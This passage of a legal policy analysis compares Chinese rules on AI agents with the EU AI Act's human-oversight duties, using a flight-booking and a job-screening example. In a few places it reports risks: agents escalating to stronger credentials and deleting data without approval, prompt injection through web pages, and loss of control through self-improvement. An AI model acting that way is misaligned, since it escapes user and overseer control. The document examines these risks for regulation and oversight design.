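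Two travel assistant providers could set different limits on their agents and both claim to follow Point 6. One might let its agent compare flights on its own, require the user's authorisation for a refundable booking under a set price, and leave non-refundable fares to the user. The other might let its agent buy non-refundable tickets under a general authorisation the user gave months earlier.

The user must also keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them. The final say has to mean that the user can find out what the agent is doing, stop it, and undo the result where possible. It cannot mean prior approval, because the agent would then decide nothing alone. Being able to stop or undo an action is enough for a calendar entry, but not for a message already sent or a non-refundable ticket. A provider that took the final say seriously would therefore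 ask the user before any irreversible action, although Point 6 does not use irreversibility as the test.

Point 6 is firmer on scope, since agents may not exceed what the user has authorised. Even this is hard to apply to everyday requests, because "Sort out my trip to Hangzhou" may or may not authorise the agent to book a hotel.

The wording on records and intervention is looser. Point 7 proposes to "explore" using blockchain and similar technologies to make agents' behaviour traceable in "key application scenarios". Point 2 promotes tools to detect, interrupt, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour, and Point 10 calls for people and software to jointly review and intercept risky actions. The Opinions do not specify who in a company must be able to stop an agent, how quickly, or how long the company must keep the records.

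### What is policy and what binds

The Opinions set no fines and no compliance date. They call safety and reliability "bottom-line requirements" (底线要求), according to a bilingual text published by Sinocism, a newsletter on China, but the document itself sets no penalty for failing to meet them. Wang Xinrui, a lawyer at Shihui Partners, describes the Opinions as a supporting document for the State Council's 2025 plan to spread AI through the economy, according to *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, a digest of Caixin's coverage. Wang thinks they are meant mainly to give governments, state-owned enterprises and large platforms rules for pilots and rollouts, and expects narrow legislation to follow.

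The State Council's plan aims for more than 70% adoption of agents and new smart devices by 2027, so the agencies that are supposed to restrain agents also have a target for increasing their use. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that the Opinions promote 19 typical uses, from scientific research to social governance.

Existing laws bind agent providers in the meantime, and the law firm Reed Smith warns multinational companies that deploying agents in China may expose them to risks under those laws. A provider whose agent reads someone's travel history needs a legal basis under the Personal Information Protection Law, and one whose agent generates text for the public probably needs a generative AI filing. But the published tests for that filing do not cover an agent's use of tools.

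Agents may face stricter rules in sensitive sectors and key industries. Under Point 11, the CAC and the relevant regulator are to decide where companies may use agents in these areas, and to apply filing, testing and product recalls under existing law. For everyday entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. An AI travel agent that can make payments doesn't fit clearly into either category, because Point 22 lists online shopping and bill payment among the consumer uses to encourage, but a payment is also a financial transaction.

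### The notice on devices with pre-installed agents

The industry ministry went further on 6 November 2026, when it published a notice on phones, tablets, wearables and other telecom devices sold with an agent installed. According to Xinhua's *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026), the ministry called for stronger management of the agent's permissions, communications, security and task execution, and added risk assessment to the process for granting devices access to the telecom network.

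The notice has force because it is tied to network access. Under China's telecom rules, a company needs a network access licence from the ministry to sell a phone on the domestic market. The notice cannot create fines, but a manufacturer whose phone fails the ministry's tests could lose the right to sell it, which would usually cost the company far more than a fine.

People's Daily Online's *手机里预装的智能体，要“持证上岗”了* (2026) highlights three requirements. The first is a unique identity code for each agent, following a series of seven national standards on how agents connect. The code lets an app or another agent verify which agent it is dealing with, and lets an investigator trace the exchange afterwards.

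The notice also requires a manufacturer that upgrades an agent on phones already in use to submit a plan to the ministry, followed by a report on the upgrade. The ministry then has experts assess it and seeks opinions before the manufacturer can formally offer the new version to users. This is stricter than the filing regime for chatbots, which mostly leaves reassessment to the provider. It may also be slow for products that change every few weeks. The notice is less clear about agents whose models run on the provider's servers, because the provider can replace the model without sending anything to the phone. It covers upgrades "over the air" and by similar methods, which could include such a change.

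App stores must get developers to declare, with an electronic signature, whether they allow agents to use their apps. An agent may not access an app without the developer's consent.

These rules mainly cover agents that come with the device. An agent downloaded later, or one built into a payment app, can perform many of the same tasks without going through the phone's risk assessment.

The national informatisation plan for 2026 to 2030 may close part of this gap. The Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the Communist Party body whose office is also the CAC, issued it in late 2026. The plan would improve "assessment and filing" for agents, for large models that run on the user's own device, and for companion services, according to the text quoted in *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* (Zhao Jingwu, 2026). Like the Opinions, the plan does not itself require companies to file anything. Companion services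 already have assessment and filing rules, so agents are likely to get them next. On-device models would need to be supervised differently from chatbots, because a provider may have no record of what a model did on someone's phone.

### The voluntary codes

In November 2026, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba, Ant and Douyin, launched a self-regulation convention on agents at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. Science and Technology Daily's *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026) describes eight measures. The security measure covers risk assessment, monitoring during operation, control of the agent's behaviour and a "circuit breaker" that cuts off an agent acting abnormally. Signatories also agree to share information about risks and deal with them jointly.

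Zhu Dianjun, a Tencent vice-president, told the newspaper that the company's approach is to ensure agents can be monitored and stopped throughout a task, block high-risk operations automatically and record every use of data and tools. These commitments are more concrete than anything in the Opinions, but they are a company's description of its own practice, and a user whose agent failed to stop could not sue Tencent for breaching the convention. She might still use it as evidence of what a careful provider can do, since Chinese courts consider what is technically possible when they judge fault.

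The other code is a guideline for assistant-type agents that the state news site Xinhuanet, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and other bodies published on 10 June 2026. It has five levels, which Xinhuanet's *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布* (2026) describes:

- L1, basic protection that meets the industry's minimum compliance requirements;
- L2, protection against ordinary attacks, with auditing;
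- L3, protection across the agent's whole life cycle against more advanced attacks;
- L4, security when agents work together across devices and organisations;
- L5, layered defences and traceable audits that can withstand persistent, sophisticated attackers.

The security levels measure how well the provider has protected the agent, not how autonomous it is, although they are numbered like the levels of driving automation. A highly autonomous agent could have L1 security, which would be dangerous.

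The guideline calls for human review of high-risk operations and, in financial services, makes it compulsory for any operation involving money. A customer tapping "pay" and a bank employee checking a transfer would both count as human review, but the employee is more likely to notice a fraud that has already deceived the customer. Companies choose whether to adopt the guideline, so the review is compulsory only for those that do. Xinhuanet also has a commercial interest in the guideline. Its article recommends grounding agents in an authoritative knowledge base and presents Xinhua's own content as a suitable one.

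### A flight to Hangzhou

Suppose a woman tells her phone to book a window seat on a flight from Beijing to Hangzhou tomorrow morning for at most 1,200 yuan. The instruction is adapted from 第一财经's *AI智能体的数据授权谁说了算* (2026), an article on agents and data. The phone's manufacturer pre-installed the agent, another company runs it, and a third developed its model. The agent must use an airline's app and a payment service.

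No Chinese instrument assigns responsibility among all these companies. The table shows where a complaint would most naturally go under the rules that exist.

| Step | What happens | Who answers first | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | She turns the agent on and gives it access to her calendar and orders | Agent provider; device maker for access built into the phone | Personal Information Protection Law; device notice |
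| App consent | The airline has declared that agents may use its app | Device maker and agent provider, if the agent enters without consent | Device notice |
| Confirmation | She approves the flight and the payment | User for what the screen showed; agent provider for what it left out; payment service for unauthorised payments | Contract; E-Commerce Law |
| Execution | The agent buys the ticket | Agent provider; airline for faults in its own app | Contract; Civil Code |
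| Log | The companies store their records | Each company for its own | Cybersecurity Law; E-Commerce Law |

The model developer is not in the table because the woman has no dealings with it. If a flaw in the model caused the mistake, she would normally claim against the agent provider, which could then try to recover what it paid her under its contract with the developer. She could also sue the developer directly under the general fault rule.

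Products differ widely at the first step, user permission. Zhang Ying's *阿宝、小微和豆包* (2026) compares the agents that Alipay, WeChat and ByteDance's Doubao offered in 2026.

| Agent | Consent from apps or mini-programs | Consent from the user | Extra protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alipay's Abao | Includes all mini-programs by default | One switch authorises access to all of them | Separate confirmation for payments and health insurance |
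| WeChat's Xiaowei | Developer must agree first | User must then authorise | Does not post to a user's feed or send mass messages; separate payment card for AI |
| Doubao's phone assistant | Developers had 30 days to refuse or set limits | User gives the instruction | Opens apps in stages according to risk |

An Alipay user who wants to limit Abao must find the settings and turn services off one at a time. Zhang expects most people will not do this, and so will expose their bills and orders without really knowing it. The Personal Information Protection Law requires consent to be informed, voluntary and explicit. A single switch covering every mini-program in Alipay is hard to reconcile with that requirement, at least for services the user has never heard of. WeChat's design is somewhat less convenient but leaves a much clearer record of what each person agreed to.

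An agent can reach an airline in three ways, according to 第一财经. It can use an interface the airline has opened to it, read the screen and imitate a person's taps, or communicate with the airline's own agent through a shared protocol. Only screen reading works without the airline's cooperation, so most disputes about an app's consent concern that method.

ByteDance and its partners tried to settle the matter with an industry protocol for screen automation, released on 14 September 2026 alongside a Nubia phone with Doubao's assistant. Developers could ban the assistant entirely, forbid screenshots, restrict posting or choose other limits. After 30 days, the assistant would gradually begin using the apps of developers that had not refused. Zhang doubts that a developer's silence counts as consent in law.

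The November notice appears to rule out that approach for pre-installed agents, because it requires developers to declare their consent. But it only prohibits agents from "forcibly" using apps that have not consented, so a company could argue that tapping a button at the user's request is not forcible. A regulator would have good reason to reject that argument, because it would defeat the purpose of the declaration.

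The Opinions do not expressly require a separate confirmation for payments, but Alipay asks for one and the five-level guideline recommends review. What the screen shows matters more than whether the user taps a button. The user can notice that the agent has chosen an evening flight if the screen gives the flight number, departure time, price and refund terms, but not if it only asks whether to pay 980 yuan. These details matter even more because agents act so quickly. Economic Daily's *拧紧智能体支付应用“安全阀”* (2026) describes an agent that chooses a cinema seat, compares prices and orders a coffee within seconds of a spoken request. Confirmation also becomes less useful when people must give it too often.

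If someone else used the agent to pay from her account, the E-Commerce Law would make the payment service bear the loss unless it could prove that she was at fault. That rule would help her less if she confirmed the payment herself after the agent misled her about the flight, and her claim would then be mainly against the agent provider.

**Execution.** Suppose she approves the right flight, but the airline has just redesigned its app and the agent taps the wrong date. Under the E-Commerce Law, a contract made through an automated system binds the party that used the system, so the airline can probably hold her to the ticket and she must seek the money from the agent provider. She would argue that the provider failed to deliver the service she asked for, or was careless in letting the agent buy from a screen it had misread. A court would also consider how autonomous the agent was, which the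 Supreme People's Court left open to argument in either direction.

Zhou Yuanwei (2026), in *智能体行业自律规则的构建和完善*, argues that when several companies take part in one task, a company that discovers a flaw in its tool may be unable to stop tasks that other companies are running. The provider that could stop them may not know about the flaw. Zhou proposes that industry rules specify whom a company must notify about a defect and how the others must respond, but says a company should not be bound merely because its tool took part in the task. An airline that has signed nothing might therefore have no duty under the code to warn the agent provider about its redesign.

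The woman needs to show what she asked for, what the agent saw, what it displayed, what she approved and what it then did. Different companies hold this evidence. The payment service has to supply its transaction records for the past three years, and companies must keep network logs, but neither is likely to contain the screen that the agent misread. The identity code can show that an agent made the booking, but not why it chose that date.

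On 6 November the China Academy of Industrial Internet published a warning, quoted by People's Daily Online, about ten risks of using agents. One is that an agent may find and use more powerful credentials without the user's confirmation, leaving no approval record, and then delete something. A log that records only approvals would not show this, so the provider needs to record each action and the credentials used for it, whether or not anyone approved.

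### How much the user takes on by saying yes

Chinese writers disagree about how far the user's authorisation should relieve the companies of responsibility. The article in 第一财经 gives authorisation the most weight. It compares the software to a legal agent. Under the Civil Code, an agent's acts bind the person it represents when they are done in that person's name and within the agent's authority, so the article attributes the software's searches, taps and orders to the user.

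The article mainly criticises "double authorisation", a rule from Chinese unfair competition cases that requires a company obtaining data from a platform to have the platform's consent as well as the user's. It argues that this rule makes no sense for agents, because the woman may tap the airline's search button herself but her agent would need permission to tap it. It also cites an August 2026 ruling in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, in which a US federal appeals court treated the user as the one accessing Amazon's site and lifted an order against Perplexity.

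The industry ministry took a different approach a month later. Its device notice requires apps to declare their consent, which creates something close to double authorisation for pre-installed agents. This protects an airline from unwanted automated traffic, but it also lets a dominant platform keep out a rival's agent.

Zhou gives authorisation less weight. He thinks that agreeing to use a service does not permit the agent to widen its own actions. He wants companies to explain what the agent can do, disclose the cost and obtain confirmation when it acts on the user's interests. He also proposes model contract terms for mistaken or unfinished tasks, so that a provider cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the agent's autonomy or a third party's tool.

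Zhao Jingwu, a law professor at Beihang University, would extend cybersecurity duties to everyone involved with an agent, including users, according to the control each actually had. He argues that placing the main burden on developers and providers no longer works, because it assumes they have the most control. Users may grant permissions carelessly or break the provider's restrictions, and outsiders can plant malicious instructions on web pages that the agent reads. Because many users do not understand what a permission does, Zhao also wants providers to explain the practical risk in plain language, and to keep logs and conduct audits that make fault easier to prove.

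Separating the airline's claim from the user's loss resolves part of this disagreement. The airline can reasonably treat a booking from the woman's account as hers, since it cannot see what she said to her phone, but that does not mean she should bear the cost of the agent's mistake. The 第一财经 article's own comparison suggests she should not, because under the Civil Code an agent that does its job badly must compensate the person it acts for. Software cannot pay compensation, so if the comparison holds, the company that runs it is the obvious party to take on that duty.

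The comparison also means that an agent that exceeds its authority does not bind the user, unless she accepts the result or the other side had good reason to believe the agent was authorised. The article concedes that a general authorisation may not match a particular task and its scope may be hard to establish afterwards. The provider designs the permission screen and holds most of the records, so it should normally bear the risk of that uncertainty.

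Zhao's approach works best for a user who disables a safeguard on purpose. Someone who bypasses a spending limit so that an agent can buy concert tickets in bulk has taken control of a risk that the provider tried to prevent. The same reasoning would be unfair to someone who accepted the default settings, because the provider chose them. Actual control is a good test only if courts consider who designed the choice as well as who made it.

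### Loss of control in Framework 3.0

Most of the rules on agents deal with ordinary failures, such as a mistaken booking. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 also considers systems that escape human control. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, wrote the framework under the CAC's guidance and released it on 14 September 2026. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, had already found growing concern about loss of control in the previous version, published a year earlier.

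The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, which brings risks from cyberspace into the physical world. It also warns that models that recursively learn and improve themselves may progress at a speed and in a direction beyond what humans can predict and control. It calls for vigilance but does not predict that this will happen. The framework's fifth governance principle includes preventing loss of control, and an appendix sets out a risk management framework for agents.

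The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 is not mandatory. Wen Yuheng, of China University of Political Science and Law, describes it in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) as a benchmark that regulators may follow when supervising AI products. Its division of roles resembles primary responsibility. Government writes the rules and monitors, while companies must build safety into the design, development, launch, operation and retirement of a system, according to 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

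Officials describe human control as a settled aim. When the CAC explained the Opinions in May, it cited Xi Jinping's call to keep AI "safe, reliable, and controllable" and listed loss of behavioural control as a risk of agents. Commenting on the device notice, the industry ministry said that AI should be used by people, serve people and be controlled by people (为人所控). Neither statement specifies who must be able to shut a system down.

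Many Chinese experts think the more extreme loss-of-control scenarios are overstated, according to Geopolitechs. They argue that an agent could escape control only with unlimited resources and permissions, and that people can always impose computing quotas, spending limits, access controls and shutdown mechanisms. These limits are useful. A spending cap, for example, would limit the damage from most errors by an agent that books travel. But the argument assumes that the agent stays within its permissions. The China Academy of Industrial Internet warns of agents that find credentials with greater access and continue the task, which is a failure of access control. A limit is reliable only if the agent cannot change it, so providers have to test whether it can.

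The preface's concern about self-improvement also applies to work outside the devices and public services that most Chinese AI rules cover. A laboratory could use a model to improve its successor for months without selling a device or offering a service to the public. The ethics review measures can apply to such research, but they set no test of controllability.

Testing is also weak for systems already on the market. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, told CCTV News (央视新闻) that China urgently needed regular professional tests to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to check whether safety guardrails work.

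## The EU AI Act: human oversight of high-risk systems

The European Union has a general AI law, which China lacks. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. It bans a few practices, requires labels or notices for others, regulates the developers of general-purpose models, and sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires human oversight of these systems, which means people must be able to understand, monitor, override and stop them while they are in use.

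The Act also divides responsibility differently, with separate duties for providers and deployers. A provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, as a supermarket chain does when it screens job applicants with software it has bought. Unless another page is named, the wording of the Act follows Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the amendments of July 2026.

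### Which systems are high-risk

A system can be high-risk because of product safety law or because of its purpose. Under Article 6(1), AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product needs a third-party safety assessment, as many medical devices do. Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its intended purpose is on a list in Annex III, which covers eight areas:

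| Area | Example |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying faces in a crowd from a distance |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in the electricity supply |
| Education | Deciding university admissions |
| Employment | Ranking job applicants |
| Essential services | Scoring credit, triaging emergency patients |
| Law enforcement | Assessing the reliability of evidence |
| Migration and asylum | Helping officials examine visa applications |
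| Justice and elections | Helping a judge apply the law to a case |

A general-purpose chatbot is not on this list, however capable it is. But a company that repurposes one to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. Cars are in a separate part of Annex I, so Article 14 does not apply to them directly. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes technical rules for vehicles. The 2026 amendment moved machinery into the same part of the annex.

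An Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or improves work that a person has already finished. This exception never covers systems that profile people, meaning they automatically evaluate someone's personal characteristics. The provider decides whether the exception applies. It must document its reasons before release and register the system in an EU database, so a regulator can at least find the decision. Chinese regulators have no such record when an ethics committee wrongly leaves a project off its list.

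The European Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline, and consulted on them until 23 June, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*. *High-Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026) explains that, under the draft, human involvement cannot change a system's intended purpose, although it may matter for the exception. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, concludes that an employer's tool may be high-risk even when a person makes the final decision.

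The European Commission's *Employment* page gives the example of software that scores CVs and produces a "top 5 candidates" list. The software is high-risk because its scores are a primary input to recruiters' decisions, even though recruiters may override it. A tool that only confirms whether a lawyer is on the official register is exempt. Classifying software by its influence on a decision is better than using the autonomy test in the Chinese ethics measures, which a hospital might avoid by having a nurse click to confirm each result.

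### Article 14 clause by clause

Paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it during use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". A provider that expects some hurried recruiters to accept every score the system gives must therefore also design for them.

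Paragraph 3 requires measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Greater autonomy therefore calls for stronger oversight. The Chinese Supreme People's Court left the corresponding question about liability open. The provider can build the measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. However, Article 9 requires the provider to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, so a warning in the manual should not replace a control that the provider could have built.

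Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable an overseer to do. In the recruitment example, the overseer is one of the supermarket's recruiters.

| Ability in Article 14(4) | What it could mean for the recruiter |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it and detect anomalies | Knowing that it misreads foreign qualifications, and seeing when scores suddenly drop |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Recognising the pull to accept a score without reading the CV |
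| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing whether 58 is a probability, a rank or a mark |
| Decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it | Inviting an applicant whom the software rejected |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Halting the screening without losing or automatically rejecting applications |

The Act requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. It does not specify a remedy, such as making a recruiter record a view of a candidate before seeing the system's score.

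Paragraph 4 also requires only that the system *enable* human oversight, "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider can comply by supplying a clear interface and a working stop button, even if the supermarket's recruiter never presses it. Competent oversight depends mostly on the deployer.

The strictest clause, paragraph 5, covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. If a stadium's cameras flag a spectator as someone on a banned list, and national law allows this use, staff may not turn the person away until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed the match. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt from the two-person rule where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law, even though a false match in these settings could lead to an arrest.

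The system's logs must identify the two people who checked the match (Article 12). For other high-risk systems, the logs must help identify risks and monitor operation, but the Act doesn't expressly require them to show who reviewed an output or whether that person disagreed with it.

### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider and then to the authorities.

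Providers and deployers must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. These logs must cover events relevant to the AI system's functioning. China's Cybersecurity Law sets the same minimum period but refers only to network logs. Under the EU Act, providers must also keep the technical documentation for ten years.

Article 26 sets no maximum workload, no minimum time per case and no rule on how many people must oversee a system. It expressly preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. *Human oversight of AI systems*, from In Principle, criticises the Act for stating the aim clearly but not the specific duties of organisations that use AI. The criticism is fair for staffing, although a deployer that gives one person ten thousand decisions a day to oversee would struggle to show it had provided the "necessary support".

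The 2026 amendment also weakened the separate duty in Article 4 to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had a "sufficient" level of AI literacy. They must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee any specific level. Article 26 still requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to have the necessary competence.

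According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, providers and deployers that breach their obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, and for the slightly larger "small mid-caps", the maximum is the lower of the two. A supermarket chain with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million, while a software company with a turnover of €10 million could be fined no more than €300,000, even if hundreds of employers use its product. National authorities and the Commission share enforcement, an arrangement that *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) calls a hybrid model.

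### The postponed timetable

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. The main reasons it gives are the late arrival of standards and guidance, and delays in setting up national authorities.

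Under Article 111, the high-risk duties apply to a system released before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. According to the regulation's explanatory recitals, one unit sold before the deadline is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model while the design stays unchanged. A provider could release a recruitment tool in November 2027 and keep selling it without an Article 14 assessment. Frequent updates will probably end many exemptions, but providers have a reason to argue that each update is minor. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

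Guidance on oversight is also less advanced than guidance on classification. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) covers which systems are high-risk. Article 96 separately requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying the technical requirements, which include Article 14. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes that without such standards companies were unsure how to demonstrate compliance.

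### One rejected application

Suppose the supermarket chain receives 3,000 applications for 40 trainee posts after the employment rules take effect. A small software company supplies the screening tool, which scores each applicant from 0 to 100. The applications of the 300 highest scorers go to recruiters. One applicant, who spent four years caring for her father, scores 58 and is automatically rejected.

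The software company is the provider, so its duties begin before the sale. It must test the tool against metrics and thresholds set in advance, examine its training data for bias, write instructions and design the oversight measures. It assesses its own compliance, because outside assessment bodies are currently involved only for biometric systems among those listed in Annex III. If it knows that the tool marks people down for career breaks, it must disclose the risk in the instructions.

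The supermarket must tell applicants that it uses the system and assign competent people to oversee it. Recruiters who read only the 300 applications that the software selected cannot catch a wrongful rejection among the other 2,700. Reading those as well, at three minutes each, would take one recruiter 135 hours, or about 19 working days, which would defeat the purpose of buying the tool.

Reviewing a random sample would be more realistic. If 5% of the rejections were wrong, there would be 135 mistakes, and a recruiter who read 270 rejected applications in about 14 hours could expect to find 13 or 14 of them. That would be enough to reveal a pattern, such as low scores for career breaks. The recruiter would then need the authority to suspend the tool and reopen earlier cases, since overriding only the mistakes in the sample would not help the other applicants who were wrongly rejected.

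If the applicant complains, Article 86 gives her a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not to a new decision. The right covers significant decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems, even when a person took part. The person who reviews her rejection should read the original CV and find out what lowered the score, because the number 58 alone does not show whether she was a good candidate.

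artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for this right, which the postponement did not expressly change. However, it depends on a high-risk classification that does not apply until December 2027, so an employer could argue that nobody can use it before then. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, adds that breaches fall in the €15 million band of fines. The amended penalty article does not list Article 86 in that band, so any fine would have to come from penalties that member states set themselves.

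### Solely automated decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

The applicant already has some protection under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, where a law authorises it or where the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

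In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this rule in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA explained its scoring only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and said its customers made the actual lending decisions. If that were right, SCHUFA would have made no decision, and the lender could say that a person had made one.

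The Court held that calculating the score can itself be the automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court reasoned that counting only the lender's formal decision would leave a gap in protection, because the lender would not have the information needed to explain that decision. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, whereas the Chinese right appears to let a company automate decisions until someone objects.

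No person looked at the application the supermarket rejected, so the decision was clearly automated. The SCHUFA ruling matters more if a recruiter approves the supermarket's rejections in bulk. The ruling concerned a score that one company sold to another, so it does not settle every case in which an employer runs the software itself. But under its reasoning, an employer would struggle to rely on a formal approval that almost never changes the result. Guidance from EU data protection authorities also requires meaningful review by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

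The same guidance accepts that a company with an exceptionally large number of applications may need automated shortlisting to enter into contracts. Even then, the applicant could require a person to reconsider her case. The GDPR thus gives her a right to a human decision that Article 86 of the AI Act does not, but only if the original decision was solely automated.

### Whether overseers catch errors

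Experiments give little reason to assume that a person who can override a system will notice when it is wrong. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson et al., 2025), the study closest to the recruitment example, 528 people chose candidates for 16 occupations with help from a simulated AI. Without advice, or with neutral advice, they selected candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Some followed biased advice even when they considered it poor or unimportant.

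Those participants were not necessarily recruiters, and they had no career at stake. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), by Gaudeul and colleagues at the Commission's Joint Research Centre, addressed that weakness with an experiment involving 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In later interviews, participants said that they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

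Expertise helps protect against automation bias, but not enough. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
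|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The study compares good advice with bad advice rather than with no AI, so it does not show that the radiologists would have done better alone.

Other researchers have questioned whether the cause is a special trust in machines. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group being civil servants. Participants followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. This still leaves a problem for Article 14, because an overseer who defers to any confident adviser will miss the system's mistakes, and a warning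 specifically about computers may not address why the overseer defers.

None of these experiments tested a full Article 14 arrangement, with a trained overseer, a suitable interface and an employer facing fines. In the hiring study, participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were as much as 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotypes, which suggests that the design of oversight can help. A provider could test its oversight measures by planting known errors and counting how many the overseers find. Article 9 requires tests with defined metrics but does not expressly require this one.

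### Who pays for harm

The AI Act provides for fines but not for compensation. For physical injury, the most important source of compensation will be the new Product Liability Directive. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly treats software as a product, including AI used over the internet, whereas the Hangzhou court in China treated a chatbot as a service. The directive does not treat information itself as a product, however, so a claim over a chatbot's false answer could still fail.

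If triage software leaves a patient untreated and she suffers lasting damage, she can claim from the software's manufacturer without proving carelessness. She must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive helps her in several ways:

- a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence if her claim is plausible, and must presume a defect if it refuses;
- a court must also presume a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm;
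- if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or causation once she shows that it is likely;
- the manufacturer remains liable for defects that come from updates within its control.

The second presumption could eventually make Article 14 relevant to compensation claims. Only after the high-risk rules apply might a missing stop function breach a mandatory requirement and so count as evidence of a defect. Under the fourth point, a manufacturer whose own update made a product dangerous cannot use a defence that Chinese law may still allow.

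The directive does not help the rejected job applicant, because it covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and data loss, but not discrimination or a lost salary by itself. She could claim under national employment discrimination law, which requires the employer to disprove discrimination once she has shown facts that suggest it. If the decision broke the GDPR, she could also claim compensation for the resulting damage, but she would have to prove that damage. Consumer groups can bring collective actions under the AI Act (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), but a job applicant is probably not a consumer.

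The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier, would have helped her more. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year. Claims against a careless deployer therefore still depend mainly on the laws of the 27 member states.

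### When the overseer takes the blame

The experiments support a broader criticism of human oversight. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the company and the technology. A recruiter is in that position if they have three minutes per CV and their manager complains about every override.

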